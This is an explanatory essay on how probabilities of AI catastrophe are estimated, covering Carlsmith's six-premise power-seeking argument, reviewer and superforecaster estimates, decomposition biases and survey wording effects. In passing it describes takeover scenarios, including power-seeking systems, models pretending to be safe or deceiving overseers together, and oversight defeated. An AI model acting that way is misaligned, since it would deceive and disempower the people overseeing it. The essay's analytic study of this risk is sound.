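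This limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe is 10% today, and they assign probability q to it later being 50% or more. Those cases contribute at least 0.5q to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero, so 0.5q can be at most 0.10 and q at most 20%. It reaches 20% only if they expect their credence to drop to zero in every other case. If they expect it to be 5% in the other cases, the limit is about 11%.

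More generally, the chance that a credence will grow by a factor of x can't be more than 1 in x. This limit covers reaching the higher level at any time, not just on a particular date, because the rule also applies to the person's credence when they first reach it. The same limit applies to optimism. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom gives survival a 0.01% chance, so they can give at most a 1% chance to ever thinking survival is 1% likely.

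### Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), written shortly after the release of GPT-4. He had noticed that people often became much more worried about AI after trying an impressive new model. This could be reasonable if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly. But many people could already predict that future models would be far better, so they should have felt most of that worry beforehand.

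His main example was GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and that after seeing it they would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model is still an abstraction, so they may guess that they would be at only 20% after seeing a scary-smart GPT-6, which gives 18% today. When the model is released and they find it scary smart, they jump to 50%.

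A bettor could exploit this mistake if there were some way to collect on bets about doom. The person expects that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will value a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom at $20. They should therefore be willing to agree now to sell the ticket for $30 in that case. But if GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they will value the ticket at $50 and still have to sell it for $30.

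Carlsmith thought he had made this kind of mistake himself. He had long expected AI to improve quickly, yet still felt a jolt when he used the latest models. After reading a 2023 paper about simulated characters in a small virtual town, he felt that he was more likely to be living in a simulation, even though he would have said a year earlier that such experiments were almost certain to happen. He compared this to the way young men go to war knowing it will be terrible, but don't take in what that means until they reach the trenches.

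The lower someone's credence, the less they should expect to become worried later. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should give at most a 1-in-50,000 chance to ever reaching 1%. If they also think GPT-6 will more likely than not be impressive, seeing an impressive GPT-6 should less than double their credence. Similarly, someone who would move to 1% if a leading journal published the case for AI risk, and who thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening, should already have a credence of at least 0.1%.

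### When the rule only seems to fail

The rule allows people to predict which way they will probably change their minds, although it is sometimes taken to forbid this. Carlsmith gives the example of someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. Their confidence will very probably rise by one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that it will drop by 99 points, so the expected change is zero. It would be a mistake for them to move to 100% before opening the paper just because the next change will probably be upwards.

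Even someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can expect to become more worried. Carlsmith illustrates this with an example from Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts. A boater thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. One mile ahead, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. If they see one, it will fall to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates still average 8%.

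Someone could think about AI the same way if they expect AGI to arrive and probably turn out fine, but don't expect to learn much about the danger until it is close. They should then expect their worry to grow as AGI approaches and fade if all goes well. But the boater's credence rises by only two points. Someone who jumps to 50% on seeing no sign must have learned something else, or their earlier number was wrong.

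Large swings in a person's p(doom) don't necessarily break the rule either, as long as they average out. Carlsmith found that on some days he could hardly see how things would go well, and on others the whole argument seemed oddly specific. Grace suggested that people may hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their number depends on which part they are thinking about. If so, the swings come from shifts in attention, and an average over many days may be a better guide to someone's view than their answer on any one day.

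### When the rule does not apply

The rule assumes that the later credence will be a sensible response to evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying may know that they will feel a crash is likely once they are on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk today, because being on the plane will frighten them without telling them anything new about its safety.

This is the most serious difficulty for Carlsmith's argument, since a critic could say that impressive AI models have the same effect. He regarded it as a judgement call, but generally trusted his future self more, because that person would know more about how AI had turned out. He also accepted that finding advanced AI less frightening than he had expected would be evidence that he was too worried now. People do sometimes react this way, because they get used to new technology quickly and it can seem less sinister once it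 is part of ordinary life. It is therefore not obvious that everyone should expect to become more worried, since most respondents to the 2020 survey had come to think the classic superintelligence scenario less likely.

It is also hard to prove that a group of people has broken the rule, because one real surprise can move many of them together. Suppose 1,000 people were at 1% before ChatGPT came out, and 500 of them are now at 10% or more. Each should have given such a rise at most a 10% chance, but they all saw the same technology develop, so the same surprise could have raised all 500. Those who expected AI to improve about as fast as it did, and whose credence rose anyway, have the most to explain.

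The rule is also of little use for judging changes that come from thinking harder. In a dialogue Carlsmith invented, someone presses a friend for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. The friend says one in 10^50 and, a moment later, one in 10^40. Under the rule, the friend should have thought such a large increase had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but it would be silly to accuse them of ignoring evidence. They never had a worked-out probability, and the same may be true of many people who give a very small p(doom) when asked.

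For this reason Carlsmith warned against sticking to an old number to stay consistent. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more convincing should say 10%, even though under the rule they had at most a 1% chance of ending up there. Carlsmith more than doubled his published estimate of 5% soon after releasing it. He said new evidence might have justified the change, but thought it might be better just to say "oops".

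## What happens when the estimate is built from separate steps?

Most people who answer surveys about AI risk give a single probability for the whole catastrophe. The alternative, decomposition, is to split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six steps and estimated about a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070. Twelve reviewers and a panel of superforecasters then estimated the same steps, so we can see which steps they disagreed on and by how much.

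### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They are also strategically aware, so they can work out what they would gain from power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the premises above it are true | Running product |
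|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
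| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The conditional probabilities in the middle column are easy to mistake for unconditional ones. Carlsmith put the chance of AI systems causing a trillion dollars of damage at 65% if the first three premises are true, but at about 14% overall.

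Carlsmith found alignment difficulty especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that won't do so in the situations it actually meets. They can also limit what a system can do, and testing should expose many problems before deployment. But a system might pretend to be safe, or a company might deploy one it had doubts about because its competitors were about to do the same.

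The 5% estimate excludes catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to seize power, and any AI catastrophe after 2070. It also excludes AI takeovers in which one of the premises is false, for which Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two.

### How far the total moves

Because the six probabilities are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the total, and moderate changes to all of them have a large effect. Lowering each premise's probability by ten percentage points would make the total 1.6%, and raising each by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, would make it about 13%.

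Changing only two premises produces a similar range. One reviewer put alignment difficulty at 15%, and another put disempowerment at 20%. Substituting these figures for Carlsmith's lowers his total to 1%. A third reviewer gave 75% and 80% for the same premises, which would raise it to 19%. A reader in 2026 who finds the first two premises nearly certain, at 95% each, would raise Carlsmith's total only to 9%.

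When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In a note from May 2022, he says his estimate has risen to above 10%. The note doesn't give new probabilities for the premises, and the text still shows the original six, so readers can't tell which of them changed. A rise from 5% to just over 10% could come from doubling the probability of disempowerment or from raising several of the six slightly. The new estimate is therefore harder to dispute in detail than the old one.

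### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it wanted only a "loose sense" of their views, because it considered even rough numbers better than words such as "plausible". Twelve reviews are public, two of them anonymous. The other ten are by the philosophers David Thorstad, David Wallace, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, the alignment researchers Neel Nanda and Nate Soares, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, and the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner.

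| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95%* | – | – | 95%* | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
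| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | – | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
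| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

*Soares used a three-step version, in which alignment difficulty depends only on timelines and a single step covers everything after it.

The highest overall estimate is almost four million times the lowest, and the median is just under 3%. Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Among the eight other reviewers who answered all six questions, these two premises each account for about a quarter of the spread in the products of their answers, measured in ratios. Timelines account for a fifth, high-impact failures for about a sixth, catastrophe for a tenth, and incentives for almost none.

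The reviewers explained some of these differences. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved suddenly or many systems deceived people together for a long time. If people failed, he thought the systems' values would probably be only slightly wrong, and might even be better than ours. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought the optimists were relying heavily on "warning shots", smaller disasters that alert people in time, and he saw many ways suitable ones might never come.

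### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy also funded a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the report. Twenty-one of them first wrote reviews and estimates on their own. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters also contributed, and could update their answers in May 2023.

| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
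|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' medians for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought people would probably be tempted to deploy dangerous systems, but that the damage would usually stay limited and that humanity would very rarely lose control for good.

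The six medians multiply to 0.2%, while the group's overall estimate was 1%. These can differ even if every forecaster was consistent, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200, but the catastrophe question allowed 130 more years than the six-step estimate and did not require its six premises.

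Carlsmith said the results had not changed his views much. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, had already assumed that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was, and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so far in the future. He also thought that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe was largely a question for philosophy. That is reasonable, but disagreement over that premise explains little of the gap, because the superforecasters' medians would have multiplied to only 0.5% even if they had given it his 95%. He did say that their numbers, and similar evidence from markets and economists, had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

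### Does a chain of steps bias the total downwards?

Several reviewers complained that this method tends to give low answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and thinks such step-by-step estimates are not worth fixing. Soares makes the case in detail in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

Part of the problem is that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If someone answers 50% to each of n questions, the product is 1/2ⁿ whatever the questions are about, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is between these two figures, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided the argument.

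Soares's answers multiply to a lower probability with six steps than with three. For three steps he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For six he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He had not changed his mind about AI, and he thought both totals were too low. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, although his overall estimate was 65%.

People may also give the later steps too little probability because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Soares points to the statistician Nate Silver, who estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination by breaking the path into stages. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably a better campaigner than expected, so his chances at the later ones should rise sharply. Similarly, if the early steps of an argument about AI come true, whoever predicted them probably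 understood something important, so the remaining steps deserve more confidence than they seemed to at the start.

Finally, catastrophe could happen in ways that the six premises leave out, so Carlsmith accepted that they give only a lower bound on the risk. For example, somebody might accidentally release a system that no one would have chosen to deploy, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith also tried restating the premises as reasons why things would go well, and got about 95% for survival. Soares replied that this was the same calculation in reverse, because humanity still survived if any one of six things went right. He thought survival might need several things to go right together. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which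 Soares stressed weren't his own estimates, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving.

Lifland objected to the goal that the calculation assumes. A good board-game player thinks about how to reach a winning position, as well as how to avoid losing on the next turn. Lifland thought people should likewise ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will ever deploy an AI system that takes over. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to ask whether one system, or one group of systems, would succeed, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that took over, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

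Carlsmith agreed that his report could have said more about the need for a state in which no one deploys such systems. But he thought estimating the chance of a very good future would bring in too many other questions, including misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to it. Lifland accepted that other dangers were outside the report's scope, but still thought a forecaster needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent an obvious AI catastrophe.

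### Some arguments really do need every step

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of predicting that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone assessing this prediction should multiply several small probabilities, because all of those things have to happen. Treating the story as a single event would hide how unlikely it is. If one cause makes several steps likely, Carlsmith thinks it should be its own premise. For the Trump forecast, that premise might be that Trump is an unusually effective campaigner.

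He also doubted that his premises missed most of the danger. Nearly any AI takeover scenario involves enormous damage followed by disempowerment, so the last three premises exclude very little. He thought that cases with weak incentives or easy alignment made up at most about half of the total risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10% instead of 5%, still far below Soares's estimate.

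A shorter version of the argument, with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because Carlsmith worked it out after getting used to the longer version. To test this better, other people would have to start from different versions without knowing the result of the longer one.

Some of the steps may also be rated too high. In a forum discussion of the draft, one participant said that good forecasters often break questions down because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. Asking what else must happen first usually lowers the estimate. Listing many possible routes to disaster can make the estimate too high, because each route may sound plausible enough to make disaster seem likely overall. Another participant responded to the complaint that 5% implies 95% confidence in safety by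 saying that most events as specific as an AI takeover don't happen. On this view, expecting a takeover requires an argument, and the probability can't be much higher than the chance that the argument is right.

Carlsmith shared some of these doubts. The scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. His premises may also contain steps that he did not estimate separately. He later observed that general arguments for AI risk rarely examine an AI system's motives in detail, or the trade-offs it would face if it were not yet powerful enough to be sure of winning, and he considered his own report "somewhat guilty" of this. A system might want more power but still decide that a takeover attempt was too risky.

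Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* questions a more basic assumption, that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power because power helps with almost anything. It presents five challenges to mathematical results that seem to support this assumption, including a result that Soares helped to prove. Whether AI systems naturally seek power may affect several premises at once, so a mistake about it can distort the total in either direction. The premises' probabilities could all be too low if AI systems naturally seek power, and all too high if they don't.

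### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead. They describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
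- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

The probability of doom is then the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that each later story fails if those before it have failed. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance of success gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Giving each story 10% yields 0.9⁴, or 66%, and giving each 90% yields 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine someone who puts most faith in alignment and gives the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order above, which makes the probability of doom 21.6%.

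Cappelen and colleagues use the method to argue that the danger is at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. That leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive, so keeping the danger below 5% requires more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight. They doubt that such confidence is justified, because AI systems may compete with people for resources and every method of oversight depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

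Their question covers a few thousand years, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Even a 0.1% chance of destruction each year adds up to about 63% over 1,000 years. Their "doom" also includes futures in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives, but not ones in which AI merely holds political power.

This method requires optimists to explain what they expect to save humanity, which is useful when the debate has mostly consisted of attacks on stories of disaster. However, it has the same mathematical weakness as Carlsmith's. Disaster happens only if all four survival stories fail, so adding a fifth with a 50% chance of success would cut a 6.25% probability of disaster to about 3%. The table shows the results for someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question.

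| How the question is divided | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Six steps, all needed for catastrophe | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories, all of which must fail | 6.25% |
| Three conditions, all needed for survival | 87.5% |

These totals come entirely from how the question is divided. A forecaster who starts with one version should therefore try another and, if the totals differ widely, give at least some of the individual answers more thought.

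### When the structure changes the answer

The blogger Liam Robins changed the structure of an estimate while keeping mostly the same underlying beliefs. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) started from 11 reasons for rejecting AI doom, compiled by the debate host Liron Shapira. They included claims that AGI isn't coming soon and that intelligence brings moral goodness. Robins estimated how likely each was to hold and arrived at a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

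The resulting 30.63% seemed too high to Robins, who reduced it for three reasons. Past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters were not very worried, and AI developers and governments were behaving as if there were little danger. The calculation was 30.63% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%. A reader pointed out that the three adjustments largely determined the outcome. Their product is 0.09, so even someone who was certain of doom after considering all 11 claims would have got 9%.

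About a year later, Robins put the total at 17.42%, or 42.22% before adjustment. The update gives the earlier figures as 3.38%, or 37.5% before adjustment, slightly higher than those first published. Robins had become more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040 and less confident that intelligence brings goodness, but more hopeful that people would notice and respond to dangerous systems.

Robins also dropped two of the three adjustments. Instead of multiplying by a factor for the superforecasters' views, the new calculation took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their estimate of 0.88% and 40% on Robins's own:

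0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Nearly all of the rise came from changing the method. The old method would have given only 3.8% with the new beliefs, while the new method would have given 15.5% with the old beliefs. Robins recognised this and called the earlier adjustments a mistake, but also admitted that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary. The old method could not produce a total above 9%, and the new one cannot produce a total below 40% of Robins's own estimate, however low the superforecasters' estimate is.

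### Finding where people disagree

A decomposition can be useful even if nobody trusts its total. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought that APS systems probably wouldn't be feasible by 2070, but that if misaligned ones were deployed, they would very likely do enormous damage. The engineer was almost sure such systems would be feasible, but gave only a 10% chance to damage on that scale. If both became certain that APS systems were feasible and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. News about AI progress should therefore affect their estimates very differently.

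Splitting the estimate into steps only works if people interpret the premises in the same way. Soares used his own idea of which AI systems were worth worrying about instead of Carlsmith's definition, so some of their apparent disagreement about alignment may have been about wording. The anonymous computer scientist may have misunderstood the catastrophe premise.

When two people do mean the same thing, they can argue about specific steps. Soares thought that a system able to cause a trillion dollars of damage would probably soon be able to kill everyone, so there might never be a warning shot. Even if one came, he expected people to waste it, because the Covid pandemic had cost around $10 trillion without leading to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

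Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but noted that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thought an AI was unlikely to be dangerous enough to cause it without also being able to disempower humanity. Carlsmith said he had been considering raising his probability of disempowerment because trillion-dollar damage and total loss of control might be more closely linked than he had assumed.

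## How much do the wording and the answer format change the answer?

A small change of wording has doubled the median probability that AI researchers give to a catastrophe. In a survey of the public, changing the answer format and adding examples of rare events lowered the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by a factor of about 750,000.

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, which has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in four surveys. Few of the respondents work on alignment. The newest survey, which Manifold traders are betting on, covered 1,580 researchers in 2024. Its announcement gives no medians for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the earlier wording effects recurred.

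The table shows the medians from the three older surveys. A dash means that AI Impacts did not ask the question that year.

| Survey | Respondents | "Extremely bad" outcome | Extinction or disempowerment | The same, through loss of control | The same, within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 5% | 10% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

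### How the surveys work

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a survey run in October 2023. The organisers contacted about 20,000 people and paid respondents $50. They tried to include everyone they could reach who had published at any of five conferences or in one journal, whereas the 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only two of those conferences. About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 answered at least one question, and 14% reached the end. Before the launch, the organisers asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to find out how people understood the questions.

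The survey software randomly assigned each person one version of a question, so the groups that answered different versions should differ only by chance. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is due to the wording.

Each respondent saw one of three similar versions of the extinction question, and 95% answered it. Nearly everyone also answered a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Some critics thought that only a handful of people had answered the extinction questions, because about a quarter of respondents saw the version with a 100-year deadline.

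The survey's questions about timing show how much wording can change a forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why full automation should take another 69 years. *2022 AI expert survey results* notes that the question about occupations had also produced much later dates in 2016, so the gap was not limited to one year's sample.

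### Three versions of one question

All three versions of the extinction question ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asks about "future AI advances" causing this, and the second asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" doing so. The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

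| Version, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | About 660 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | About 660 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

Adding the deadline lowered the mean probability by 1.8 points, which makes sense because a catastrophe within 100 years is a narrower event than a catastrophe at any time. Taken literally, the difference puts about a ninth of the risk more than a century away. That share is small enough to fit the view of a commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, who considered it far-fetched, though logically possible, that much of the risk lay so far in the future.

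The answers about loss of control are harder to defend. If people's inability to control AI systems causes a catastrophe, then AI advances have caused a catastrophe. The reverse doesn't hold, because a dictator could use perfectly obedient AI to disempower everyone else permanently. The general event therefore includes the loss-of-control event and some others:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(AI catastrophe through loss of control) + P(AI catastrophe by any other route).

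Means should add up in the same way, although medians need not. In the survey, the overall mean of 16.2% should equal the 19.4% mean for one route plus the mean for all other routes. The mean for the other routes would then have to be −3.2%, which is impossible for a probability.

The respondents broke this rule only as a group, since each of them saw just one version. If every researcher would have given loss of control a probability no higher than the one they gave AI catastrophe in general, the share answering 10% or more could not be higher for loss of control, apart from sampling error. In the published version of the 2023 paper, Grace and her co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The 51% must belong to the loss-of-control version, since no other version had a median as high as 10%. The share for the general version was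 at least 38% but less than half.

The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion moved, since the mean rose by only a fifth. Researchers favour round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share giving 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half.

### Why a narrower event might seem likelier

Different people answered each version, but chance differences between them probably don't explain the 3.2-point gap between the means. If individual answers varied by about 25 points around each mean, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time between groups of this size. A smaller sample in 2022 also had the same two medians.

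After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested another explanation, which is that people may judge how likely an event is by how well it fits a familiar story. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found the same thing in 1983. People in their experiment gave a higher probability to a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood than other people gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Mentioning loss of control makes an AI catastrophe easier to imagine, just as mentioning an earthquake makes a flood easier to imagine. Someone who sees only the words "future AI advances" has to think of the routes to disaster unaided. If this explains the survey results, the answers to the general question may be too low, and the 10% may not be too high.

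Respondents may also have misread the question about the inability to control AI "causing human extinction". It was meant to ask for the chance that people lose control and this causes extinction, but it could be read as asking for the chance of extinction if people have lost control. This conditional probability can be much higher. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that people will fail to control advanced AI, and a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment if they fail. The researcher would answer 10% on the intended reading and 25% on the conditional reading.

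A survey could test these two explanations by asking some people for the chance that "people lose control of AI systems and this causes" a catastrophe. If the misreading explains the high answers, this wording should bring them below those for the general question, but if the vividness of the story explains them, they should stay high.

### Extremely bad outcomes

Answers to the separate question about extremely bad outcomes conflict in the opposite direction. Respondents had to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9% in 2023, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. Yet assuming that the technology arrives should make a catastrophe more likely, and "extremely bad" seems broad enough to include both extinction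 and permanent disempowerment.

The commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* pointed out that such answers would be consistent if some people believe severe disempowerment is good. A few researchers hold views like this, including the Summit respondent who thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad.

The answer format may matter as well. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to think about the good ones, and any points given to those can't go to extinction, whereas someone answering the general question sees only one terrible outcome and an empty box. The survey changed the event, the assumption and the format together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

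Grace considers the vagueness of these outcomes one of the survey's real weaknesses. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she notes that some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction when they had the chance, and that AI researchers often seem more concerned about those dangers. News reports that describe the result as a 5% chance of human extinction are misleading, because the number also covers outcomes that each respondent considered similarly bad, and nobody asked them to separate the two.

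### From 5% to one in 15 million

The largest known effect of format comes from a 2023 study by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. Members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction when asked in the usual format, and about 1 in 15 million when asked in a different one.

According to AI Impacts, the people who gave the tiny probabilities had first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. They then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median probability of human extinction was 50 times lower than the probability given for the lightning death.

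These people saw both the examples and the new format, so comparing them with the 5% group doesn't show which change made the difference. Either could plausibly have a large effect. Asking for a percentage encourages people to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the smallest of these above zero is 1%, which is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. In the "1 in X" format, people can easily add another zero. The examples show people how small a probability can be, but they also suggest that extinction belongs on a list of very rare events.

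Separating the effects of answer format and examples would take four groups of people, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (with or without). It would also help to show a fifth group examples of likelier disasters. If that group's answers rose to match, people would be taking the examples as hints about what to say.

### Does "5%" mean something far smaller?

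If AI researchers react to formats as the public did, their median of 5% might represent a belief closer to 0.0001%. Grace takes this possibility seriously but doubts that it is a big problem, partly because rounding is unlikely to explain an answer of 5%. Someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%.

That works for people who start with a tiny number in mind and have to round it. But many respondents probably have no number until they see the question. They might write 5% to mean "unlikely but possible", and "1 in 100,000" to mean the same thing in another format. It isn't clear that either number would be their real credence.

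Grace's argument from the other answers is stronger. If 5% really means less than 1%, she asks, what do 10% and 50% mean? Many researchers gave figures like these, and it would be odd if they were all trying to express minuscule probabilities. It would be just as odd if many people put the risk above 10% and many put it close to zero, but hardly anyone put it around 5%.

This dispute affects the median much more than the mean. At least 38% of researchers gave 10% or more to the general question, so at most 62% gave 5% or less. If all of them had really meant zero, the mean would fall by at most 3.1 points (62% × 5%), from 16.2% to about 13%, and the median would fall from 5% to zero. For a reader who doubts that the small probabilities were meant literally, the mean is therefore more trustworthy than the median, although people usually prefer the median because a few extreme answers can't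 distort it.

Respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than their colleagues. If thinking about other rare events sharply lowered people's estimates, Grace would also expect these respondents to give much lower numbers, because they would have had time to compare AI risk with lightning strikes and plane crashes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it.

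Finally, Grace knows of only one study that has found such an extreme effect. Even if other studies confirmed it, researchers would still have to show that the tiny numbers are more accurate than the ordinary ones. That seems right, especially since a lightning strike, for which there are records of past deaths, is not much like an unprecedented technology.

Formats can also push answers upwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard University answered a version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. Respondents chose a band instead of typing a number, and the question had an added phrase in brackets that included the word "unimpeded". If they took this to mean that nobody would try to prevent a catastrophe, they were giving a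 conditional probability, which would naturally be higher.

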